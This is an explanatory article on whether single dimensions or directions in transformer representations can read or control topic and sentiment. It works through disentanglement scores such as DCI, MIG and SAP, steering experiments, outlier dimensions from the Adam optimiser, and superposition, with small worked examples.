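# Disentangled contextual representations: can single dimensions of a transformer's embeddings control topic and other meanings?

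## What it means for one dimension to control topic

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost every current language model, turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers and uses those numbers to predict the next piece. The list depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "a loan from the". Researchers call this list a contextual representation, a contextual embedding or a hidden state. Those who study disentangled representations ask whether one entry can control one recognisable property, such as topic, sentiment or tense, without changing the others. The entry may be in the list the model computes or in a transformed version of it.

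With such an entry, an auditor could check a single number to see whether the model is treating a text as sport. An engineer could increase the number to get more sport in the output, or hold an entry at zero to remove its concept from the computation entirely, for example to keep a patient's gender from affecting a suggested diagnosis. These uses are valuable enough that people will label thousands of texts, train a second network, and perhaps accept a retrained model whose predictions are slightly worse.

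### From tokens to word probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next in the common design, where the model predicts each token from the ones before it. An embedding matrix holds one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token in the text, regardless of context.

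Each layer then adds to the vector at every position twice. The attention block compares the vector at a position with those at the same and earlier positions, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of those vectors, each passed through a learned matrix. This is how an earlier "river" can affect the vector for "bank". The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the vector.

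Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer only adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it, so an experimenter can change the vector partway through the model and expect the change to affect later layers.

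At the end the model multiplies the last vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step in one line:

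Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the last vector for the text x and γ(y) is the column for the token y.

In this formula, adding 1 to entry k of the last vector changes each token's logit by entry k of that token's column. Control of topic at this last step would mean, for example, that entry k is 2 in the columns for "goal", "match" and "referee" and 0 in all others. Adding 1 would then multiply the odds of "goal" against any word outside sport by e², about 7.4. If the entry were also 2 for "wonderful", the same change would also make the text more cheerful. (Real models rescale the vector just before this step, which complicates the arithmetic a little.) The effect of a change earlier in the network can't be looked up this way, because the remaining layers act on the change before it reaches the output.

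### Dimensions, directions and subspaces

A dimension is one entry of the vector. A direction is a line through the space of possible vectors, and moving along it usually changes many entries in fixed proportions. Every dimension is also a direction, because changing only that entry moves the vector along one axis. Several directions together span a subspace.

The individual dimensions may have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the residual stream, and rotated all the matrices that touch it to match, the model would behave identically. By that argument, there is no more reason to expect topic to be in entry 412 than to be spread across all the entries. Trained models depart somewhat from this theory, and Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes the departure to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales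 its updates separately for each dimension.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as directions. The strong form of the hypothesis, that this is true of every feature, faces counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists findings that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that it is true of some features, is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee, Canby and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. If the hypothesis holds for sport in some model, that model has a sport direction, but not necessarily a sport dimension. The directions for different features also don't have to be at right angles, since a model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap (superposition).

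Two numbers are enough to see the difference. Let a text have topic t = 2, meaning its amount of sport, and sentiment s = 1. Instead of storing t and s, store

a = (t − s)/√2 ≈ 0.71 and b = (t + s)/√2 ≈ 2.12.

This 45-degree rotation loses no information, because topic and sentiment can be recovered as t = (a + b)/√2 and s = (b − a)/√2. Adding 1 to a raises topic from 2 to 2.71 but also lowers sentiment from 1 to 0.29. Someone who checked only whether the text was more about sport would correctly conclude that the first stored number controls topic, but would miss that the text had also become gloomier. Raising topic by 1 without changing sentiment requires adding 0.71 to both numbers. This representation therefore has a direction that changes only topic, but no single dimension that does so.

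### The meaning of "disentangled"

The stored pair (a, b) is complete but entangled, in a sense that predates transformers. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) wanted networks to "disentangle the factors of variation", the properties that tend to change independently of one another in the data. In a photograph, these include the lighting and the shapes and materials of the objects. Bengio and his colleagues distinguished this aim from invariance. A topic detector that ignores sentiment is invariant to it, and may discard it. A disentangled representation keeps topic and sentiment in separate places, because nobody knows beforehand which factor a later task will need. They also expected some factors to need several numbers, as an object's position needs three.

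Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) made the idea more precise. Factors might be whatever one can change separately, and a representation disentangles them if a simple transformation, ideally one that uses only a few of its elements, recovers each factor. The essay also describes an early case involving topic, in which a network learned from unlabelled Amazon customer reviews. Some hidden units specialised in the type of product (book, video, music) and others in whether the review was positive, though the separation was never perfect. This finding concerns what the units respond to and leaves open what would happen if someone increased a unit's activation.

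Researchers still don't agree on a definition of disentanglement (*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, 2024). Higgins, Amos and colleagues proposed the first formal one in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It is based on symmetries, meaning transformations of the world and the matching transformations of the vector. The 2024 paper reviews a strict definition in which changing a single dimension changes a single factor and no others. Looser definitions allow each factor a small group of dimensions, provided the group carries nothing else.

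### Readable, controlled, isolated

Saying that a dimension "carries" a factor can mean three things, which need not all be true together. A factor is readable from a dimension if one can predict the factor's value from the dimension's value. The dimension controls the factor if changing the dimension changes the factor in the model's output. It isolates the factor if that change leaves the other factors in the output unchanged. In the rotated pair above, the first number predicts the amount of sport fairly well and controls it, but does not isolate it.

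Researchers usually test whether a factor can be read from a representation by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two reasons why an accurate probe shows little about causation. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the factor, as word frequency does with part of speech, and later layers may never use the information it detects.

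*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network in which a probe can recover information that doesn't affect the output. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k, and k. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second value affects the output. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that value never changes the output.

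Real language models have dimensions that come close to this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and the weight on each vector is called a latent. One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". It is easy to interpret because 82% of the tokens that activate it most are among the twenty vocabulary tokens its dictionary vector points to. Yet turning it up during a neutral prompt barely changes the probability of those twenty tokens. After the opening "She saw a", a moderate increase produced an ordinary sentence about a teacher, which the experimenters counted as no effect, although it could be a faint reference to primary school. A large increase produced "school"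 over and over. Nothing about the inputs to another latent, in layer 22, suggested hair, but turning it up by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The same latent rarely scored high on both interpretability from its inputs and steering, so anyone who picks a dimension in the obvious way, by looking at the texts that activate it, will often pick one that steers badly.

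### Steering

Turning a latent up is a form of steering, the general name for adding to or overwriting part of a representation while the model runs. In its commonest form the experimenter replaces the vector h by

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α sets the strength. If v has a 1 in one entry and 0 in all the rest, this is control by a single dimension.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, study why a direction that matches a concept often fails to produce it, using 50 concepts and four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the next tokens that express it. For small pushes along the direction, the change in P is the product of three quantities. Capacity is how far the push moves the output. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.03 when P is 0.001. Alignment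 is the correlation between the tokens whose scores the push raises and the tokens that express the concept. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Poor alignment could reverse the effect, so that a push towards the concept made it less likely. The same direction could be well aligned in one context and badly aligned in another.

A push towards sport may therefore work well after "Yesterday we went to see" but do almost nothing after "Preheat the oven to", where almost no sporting word is likely. Pushing harder is a poor solution. Shafran and Geva found that while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%. Less likely tokens gained much only as the text became less fluent. Saying that a dimension controls topic is thus a claim about its average effect across contexts, within some range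 of strengths.

They also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. These steered between 17% and 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and detected the concepts only 3% less accurately. The best direction for detecting a concept is evidently not the best one for steering it, though in this case a compromise between the two did both well.

### Why topic is a hard case

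One number can represent sentiment because sentiment runs from bad to good, but topic has many values with no natural order. If cooking were 1, politics 2 and sport 3 on a single dimension, politics would be the midpoint of cooking and sport, although the topics have no such relationship. Placing three topics at equal distances from one another takes two dimensions, and placing K topics this way takes K − 1. The standard way to read off a feature with K possible values, as Lee and colleagues formalise it, is to compute K scores and take the largest. A single dimension can represent the amount of one topic, such as sport, but the whole topic variable takes a group of dimensions, as Bengio and colleagues foresaw for other factors. The effects of these dimensions cannot be fully independent, because word probabilities sum to one and more sport therefore means less of something else.

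Topic also correlates with vocabulary, genre and tone. Under the causal definition in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), correlated features can still be disentangled. The sign of disentanglement is independent support, meaning that any value of one feature can occur with any value of the other. Topic and tone meet this condition, since people do write cheerful obituaries, though rarely. Vocabulary fails it because a text about football can hardly avoid football words, and a topic dimension that left word choice unchanged would have no effect. Genre falls somewhere between, since "recipe" could be a genre or a topic. A claim that a dimension isolates topic therefore needs a list of the factors that should stay fixed, such as sentiment, tense and formality, and a different list can change the verdict on the same dimension.

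The correlations also undermine evidence that topic can be read from a dimension. If every sports text in a collection is upbeat, a sentiment dimension will look like a sport dimension on any probe. Telling them apart requires texts that pair each topic with both positive and negative sentiment. The old Amazon reviews happen to suit this, since they include praise and criticism of books, videos and music.

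## Scoring disentanglement from labelled text

Reviews labelled for both topic and sentiment are enough to score how well a representation separates the two. A researcher runs each review through the model, records the vector, and compares the vectors with the labels. Most disentanglement scores come from work on images, where a program draws an object and the researcher sets its position, size and colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that many of these scores start with the same kind of table. It has a row for each dimension of the vector and a column for each factor, such as topic or size, and each cell measures how much the dimension reveals about the factor. The scores differ in how they calculate the cells and how they reduce the table to a single number.

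### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, divided disentanglement into three criteria, abbreviated DCI. Disentanglement, in their narrow sense, means that each dimension captures at most one factor. Completeness means that each factor is captured by a single dimension. Informativeness means that the whole vector contains enough information to predict the factors.

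To compute the scores, one trains a separate predictor for each factor, using a method that also shows how heavily it relied on each dimension. With linear regression this is the size of the weights, and with a forest of decision trees it is the share of the splits that use the dimension. Write R_ij for the importance of dimension i in predicting factor j. Dividing each row by its sum gives P_ij, the share of dimension i's importance that goes to factor j. With K factors, the disentanglement of dimension i is

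D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

This is one minus the entropy of the row. It equals 1 if the dimension matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average of the D_i, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so a useless dimension has no effect on it. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns. If Q_ij is the share of factor j's importance that goes to dimension i, and there are N dimensions, then

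C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_N Q_ij

Eastwood and Williams measure informativeness by prediction error, so in their tables a lower number is better.

The choice of predictor can change the result. Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on computer-drawn images of a teapot that varied in five factors, two for viewing angle and three for colour. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, scored 0.29 for disentanglement with linear predictors and 0.50 with forests. They also compared two variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With linear predictors, the ordinary version scored 0.67 and the version designed for disentanglement scored 0.66. With forests, the ordinary version scored 0.86 and the other scored 0.90.

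### Scores based on a gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that needs no trained predictor. They used mutual information, written I(z; v), which is the number of bits by which knowing z reduces one's uncertainty about v. Their mutual information gap (MIG) takes the dimension with the most information about a factor and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

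MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(z_first; v_k) − I(z_second; v_k) ] / H(v_k)

Here H(v_k) is the entropy of factor k, its total information in bits, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

The subtraction is meant to detect rotated representations. In the rotated pair from the previous section, a = (t − s)/√2 and b = (t + s)/√2, let t and s each be 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Half the time a is zero, which leaves the topic undetermined, and otherwise a determines it. So a carries half a bit about topic. By the same reasoning, a and b each carry half a bit about both topic and sentiment. Every gap is therefore zero, and so is the MIG, although the pair together determines both factors perfectly. DCI disentanglement and completeness are also zero. Rotating the pair back raises all these scores to 1. The scores therefore depend on the basis, and a low score for a transformer's original dimensions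 doesn't rule out that well-separated directions exist.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar et al., 2017) introduced the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score, which has the same form. Each cell measures how well one dimension alone predicts a factor, using the share of variance explained (R²) if the factor is a quantity and accuracy if it is a category. SAP is the gap between the best and second-best dimensions for each factor, averaged over all factors.

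MIG and SAP compare dimensions within a column of the table. Neither compares factors within a row, so neither penalises a dimension for carrying two factors. Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, added a companion score, MIG-sup, which takes the gap along each row instead:

MIG-sup = (1/J) Σ_j [ Î(z_j; v_first) − Î(z_j; v_second) ]

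Î is mutual information divided by the factor's entropy, and J is the number of dimensions that carry any information about the factors. A representation scores 1 on both MIG and MIG-sup only if dimensions and factors match one to one.

### Three representations scored by hand

Suppose every text is about either sport (t = 1) or cooking (t = 0), and is either favourable (s = 1) or unfavourable (s = 0). All four combinations are equally common, so each factor has an entropy of one bit. Three representations could store these facts as follows:

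- Separate: z₁ = t and z₂ = s.
- Copied: z₁ = t, z₂ = t and z₃ = s.
- Packed: z₁ = 2t + s, and z₂ is random noise.

| | MIG for topic | MIG for sentiment | MIG | MIG-sup | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copied | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Packed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the separate representation, z₁ has one bit of information about topic and z₂ has none, so the gap is 1. The gap for sentiment is also 1. SAP reaches only 0.5 because guessing a two-valued factor is correct half the time, so the second-best dimension's accuracy never falls below 0.5.

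In the copied representation, z₁ and z₂ both have the full bit about topic, so the gap is 1 − 1 = 0, even though each dimension encodes only one factor. If a forest relies equally on the two copies, the importance table has rows (½, 0), (½, 0) and (0, 1). Each row has only one nonzero entry, so disentanglement is 1. The completeness of topic is 1 − log₃ 2, or 0.37, and averaging that with sentiment's 1 gives 0.68. This completeness score is a little arbitrary, because a regression that penalises the total size of its weights can put all the weight on one copy without increasing the penalty, and completeness would then be 1.

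In the packed representation, z₁ takes the values 0 to 3, one for each combination of topic and sentiment. Because z₁ determines both factors and z₂ is noise that carries no information about either, MIG reaches its maximum score. But 1 stands for a favourable text about cooking and 2 for an unfavourable one about sport, so a step from 1 to 2 changes both factors. The row for z₁ in the importance table is (1, 1), which gives shares of ½ and ½, so disentanglement is 1 − log₂ 2 = 0. MIG-sup is also 0.

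Packing happened in *FAVAE* (2019), which studied sequences such as the path of a reaching movement. A heavy penalty during training gathered all the factors into one latent, and MIG went up. The paper excluded such cases from its comparison. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) reported DCI disentanglement alongside MIG for this reason. Kumar and colleagues warned of both problems with SAP. For copied factors, they suggested grouping strongly correlated dimensions and scoring the groups.

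Whether copying is a fault depends on the purpose. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, argued that disentanglement shouldn't require a factor to occupy few dimensions. An angle, for instance, is better stored as a sine and a cosine, because 359 degrees then lies next to 0. But someone who wants to erase topic by holding one dimension at zero will fail if another dimension holds a copy. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) proposes two scores that would detect the copy. The first is the accuracy of predicting the factor from a single dimension, which should be high, and the second is the accuracy from all the remaining dimensions, which should be low. In the copied representation both accuracies are perfect, so the second score is the worst possible.

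Several other scores are common. Higgins et al. (2017) take pairs of examples that share the value of one factor, average the differences between their vectors, and measure how accurately a linear classifier can tell from this average which factor the pairs share. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, hold one factor fixed, find the dimension that varies least, and measure how reliably that dimension identifies the factor. Ridgeway and Mozer use two scores, modularity and explicitness. Modularity measures how far each dimension's mutual information is concentrated on one factor, and explicitness measures how well a simple classifier recovers the factors from the whole vector.

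### Topics with more than two values

Real topic labels have many values, and MIG then fails in a way that the two-topic examples don't show. With four equally common topics, a representation could give each topic its own dimension, which is 1 for texts on that topic and 0 for the rest. This is about as good as a topic representation can get. But if topic counts as one factor with four values, each dimension carries the same 0.81 bits about it, so the gap between the best dimension and the runner-up is zero.

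The usual remedy is to turn each value into a separate yes-or-no factor, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) do in *From Isolation to Entanglement* for a related score. This raises the MIG a lot, but not quite to 1. A text about cooking is not about sport, so the cooking dimension carries 0.12 bits about whether a text is about sport. The MIG of the ideal representation is therefore (0.81 − 0.12)/0.81, or 0.85.

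### The labels these scores need

All these scores need a list of the factors and the value of each factor for every example. The usual image collections supply both. Chen and colleagues used one in which a program drew simple shapes at 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions, and they sampled the factors uniformly and independently. Eastwood and Williams also sampled each of their teapot's factors independently. The scores of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih also require the experimenter to be able to produce new examples with one factor fixed and the others varying. Estermann and colleagues left out these two scores for this reason.

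Ordinary text rarely meets these conditions. Suppose that 90% of the sports texts in a collection are favourable and 90% of the cooking texts are unfavourable, and that the representation is still perfect, with z₁ = t and z₂ = s. Sentiment now carries 0.53 bits of information about topic, so the gap for topic falls from 1 to 0.47, although the representation has not changed. A predictor of topic can still use only z₁, so DCI disentanglement can stay at 1.

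Correlation between factors can also inflate a score. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with the dimension that correlates with it best and averages the correlations. If sport and praise nearly always occur together, any mixture of the two correlates strongly with both. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) proved that the MCC of a thoroughly mixed representation approaches 1 as the factors become perfectly correlated, and they observed false scores as high as 0.97. They built their representations directly from known factors instead of training networks, so the error could only come from the score. On text where topic and tone are correlated, a good representation can therefore get a low MIG, and a bad one can get a high MCC.

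A harder problem is that "meaning" has no agreed list of factors. A dimension might be high for texts about football and tennis and low for everything else. It counts as pure if the labels include "ball games", but scores lower if they list football and tennis separately, because it then carries two factors. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with an electrical circuit, whose current, resistance and voltage can all be measured, although any two determine the third. The right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation. A short list of factors also inflates the score, since a dimension that carries both topic and formality looks pure if nobody has labelled formality.

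One way around these problems is to generate the text by machine. Mueller and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar with random choices, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). This let them set the correlation between, for example, science and positive sentiment. A study of text autoencoders also used synthetic sentences to compare six scores. However, the sentences are much simpler than real ones, and Mueller and colleagues list the narrowness of their text among the study's limitations.

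### Scores for language-model representations

Mueller and colleagues used their sentences to score two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They compared the original dimensions with the latents of several kinds of sparse autoencoder, using an extension of DCI that adds explicitness, which measures how simple a predictor can be and still recover the factors. All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but the original dimensions did not. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many latents, even though most latents responded to one concept. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten latents. This resembles the copied representation on a larger scale, although the ten latents may each cover a different part of the concept.

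Some of the autoencoders' lead in disentanglement scores may come from their size, since a sparse autoencoder can have thousands of latents for a handful of labelled concepts. Joshi and colleagues scored a representation that mixes its factors linearly, and varied only the number of dimensions. Its DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the factors were just as mixed.

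Longer vectors also make chance matches more likely, since among thousands of dimensions a few will correlate with any set of labels. In a small simulation with half as many dimensions as examples, Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise. Their approximate formula for the chance level, up to a constant, is √(2 ln m / n) for m dimensions and n examples. For the 4,096 dimensions of a mid-sized Llama model and 400 labelled texts, this gives about 0.2, high enough to be mistaken for a weak topic dimension. Joshi and colleagues recommend publishing the score of a random representation alongside the real one.

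MIG gives much lower figures for sparse autoencoders than DCI disentanglement does. *AlignSAE* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained with labels so that each concept gets its own latent. Its MIG was 0.173 on a task with six concepts, against 0.000 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder of the same design, and 0.035 against 0.004 on a task with twenty relations. The ordinary autoencoder would be expected to score zero if several latents shared each concept, so its score doesn't show that the latents are impure. The labelled version's gain is large in relative terms, but its six-concept score is still far below the score of about 0.93 that ideal latents would get for six equally common concepts, by the calculation used above for four topics.

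### A perfect score without control

The formulas for MIG, DCI and SAP use only the vectors and the labels, not the model's output or anything from later layers. A dimension with a perfect score, like one with an accurate probe, may therefore have no effect on the output. It may also control topic but affect other meanings too. This would happen in the separate representation if the next layer used z₁ to raise the probability of sporting words and z₁ + z₂ to raise the probability of cheerful ones, and the MIG would still be 1.

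A bad score is also inconclusive. If later layers read only the first copy of topic in the copied representation, that one dimension controls topic completely, even though the MIG score for topic is zero.

Mueller and colleagues checked whether this matters in real models. They predicted from the high disentanglement scores that turning up a latent would seldom disturb other concepts. For each concept, they then turned up the latent that correlated best with it. The intended concept generally became stronger, but many unrelated concepts shifted too, even in the best autoencoders.

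## What the dimensions of an ordinary transformer encode, and where topic is found

The original dimensions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored badly for disentanglement in the tests by Mueller and colleagues. This is unsurprising, because almost nothing in a transformer's arithmetic ties a meaning to any one dimension of the residual stream. By contrast, some of the numbers inside the feed-forward blocks have clear effects on the output. Topic, however, is mostly found in directions that combine many dimensions.

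### Rotating the residual stream

A short calculation shows why, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, rotating the residual stream and its matrices together leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Let x be the residual-stream vector, A a matrix that a layer uses to read it, and B a matrix that a layer uses to write to it. A rotation R turns every vector without changing its length, and its transpose Rᵀ turns the vector back. Now replace every x with Rx, every B with RB and every A with ARᵀ. A layer then reads

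(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax

which is exactly what it read before. The same substitution works for the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the rotated model gives every token the same probability as the original. The training loss depends only on those probabilities. For any model with a neat sport dimension, there are therefore countless equally good models in which sport is spread over every dimension.

Normalisation, which rescales the vector before a layer uses it, limits this freedom slightly. The simpler method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change. It also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but the matrix that follows can absorb these factors. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, but still treats all individual dimensions alike.

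If features point in random directions in a model with d dimensions, each has a small component in every dimension, typically about 1/√d of its length. With 1,280 dimensions this is about 0.028, so a feature for sport would slightly change the value of every dimension.

### Outlier dimensions and the Adam optimiser

Trained models don't quite fit this description. Tim Dettmers found that a few residual-stream dimensions in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* investigates the cause, using a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer of that model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point.

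To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. If one entry is 20 and the other 1,279 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 74. If features lie in random directions, it should be near 3. The real vectors had a kurtosis far above that, but after a random rotation it fell to almost exactly 3. The original axes were therefore special in some way, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

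The team then tested possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. Rounding errors were another possible cause, because computers store these numbers with limited precision. But when they rotated all the weights of a trained model, its loss hardly changed, which counts against that explanation.

Next they trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the first, every layer used the same rotation, and the outliers disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the rotated basis where the layers did their calculations. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so a model can predict well without outliers.

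That left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each weight. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), the step is along (3, 1), and rotating the axes doesn't change its direction relative to the gradient. Adam divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so its first step is along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam's first step is along (1, 0), the same direction as the gradient. Rotating the axes therefore changes the direction of Adam's first step by 27 degrees relative to the gradient.

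The Anthropic team didn't test training without Adam. In a follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples says that a model trained with plain gradient descent has no privileged basis. In his account, gradient descent doesn't push features away from the axes, but features are very unlikely to line up with the axes from a random starting point. He guesses that a model switched from Adam to gradient descent partway through training would keep its privileged basis.

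A dimension can be important to a transformer without encoding meaning. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues (2022) set the outlier dimensions of a large model, at most seven of them, to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600% to 1,000%, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the very largest values act as a fixed offset and draw attention towards particular tokens, such as the first in the text. These values stay nearly constant whatever the text, so they can't be used to identify its topic.

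### The interpretability illusion for BERT

The less extreme dimensions often look meaningful. A common way to interpret a dimension is to run thousands of sentences through the model, sort them by their value on that dimension, and read those at the top. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) applied this method to BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. The paper's "neurons" are dimensions of the hidden state after the last layer, so the rotation argument applies to them.

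The main example is dimension 221. In one collection of text, the sentences with the highest values on it seemed to share a simple concept. In another collection, the top sentences shared an unrelated concept. Someone who looked at only one collection would have confidently given the dimension the wrong label. Random directions, which mix all the dimensions arbitrarily, looked just as meaningful.

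Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and to the narrowness of ordinary text collections. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The sentences with the highest values in any direction lie near one edge of the collection's cloud of vectors, so they will often have something in common. In another collection, the sentences near that edge are different and may have something else in common.

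Suppose a dimension is highest for match reports in a newspaper archive and for desserts in a collection of recipes. Someone might label it a football dimension from the archive or a dessert dimension from the recipes, but perhaps neither label would fit a third collection. Such mislabeling is a particular danger for claims about topic, because text collections differ so much in topic.

The study distinguishes three kinds of concept. Local concepts hold only in a small region of the space, dataset-level concepts hold across a whole collection, and global concepts hold across collections. An auditor who wants to read topic from one number needs a global concept. Looking at the top sentences in one collection can't establish that a concept is global, and an auditor who looks at several collections still needs to compare the results with those from random directions.

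### Neurons have axes of their own

The first matrix in a feed-forward block turns the residual-stream vector into a longer hidden vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the hidden vector has 14,336. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for one dimension of the hidden vector.

The block's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first applies the 45-degree rotation used earlier for topic and sentiment, the vector becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the neighbouring matrices can't absorb a rotation here. Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, but these also act on one number at a time. *Encoding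 and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this separate treatment of neurons encourages networks to concentrate meaning in individual neurons to some extent, but doesn't eliminate neurons with several meanings.

The most famous meaningful unit comes from a recurrent network, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running state. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with a state of 4,096 numbers, or units, to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on this state to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and one unit stood out. That unit alone classified 92.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9%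 for the whole state. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, the reviews came out positive or negative.

Sentiment could therefore be both read from this unit and controlled through it. The researchers showed examples of the generated reviews but didn't measure whether anything besides sentiment changed. The network also stored sentiment in other units. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* repeated the classification on four sentiment collections and found that removing the unit hardly hurt the classifier, and that 100 random units did better than the sentiment unit alone. This resembles the copied representation in the previous section. It may also matter that the network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment helps predict much of the text.

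### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Most neurons are harder to label. Language models have many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One such neuron, in an image classifier, was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half the variation in its neuron's activity. An earlier study of a small language model found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron.

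One possible reason is that the features don't line up with the axes. In the rotated pair from the first section, both numbers were polysemantic because each mixed topic with sentiment, and rotating the axes back by 45 degrees separated the two. A second reason is superposition, in which there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own dimension.

For example, three topics can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

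sport = (1, 0)  
cooking = (−0.5, 0.87)  
politics = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read the amount of a topic by multiplying the vector by the topic's direction entry by entry and adding the results. A text about sport alone gives 1 for sport and −0.5 for each of the other topics. If the next layer applies a ReLU, the negative values become zero and the readings are exactly right. A text about both sport and cooking has the vector (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for each of the two, half the true strength, because the topics interfere with each other.

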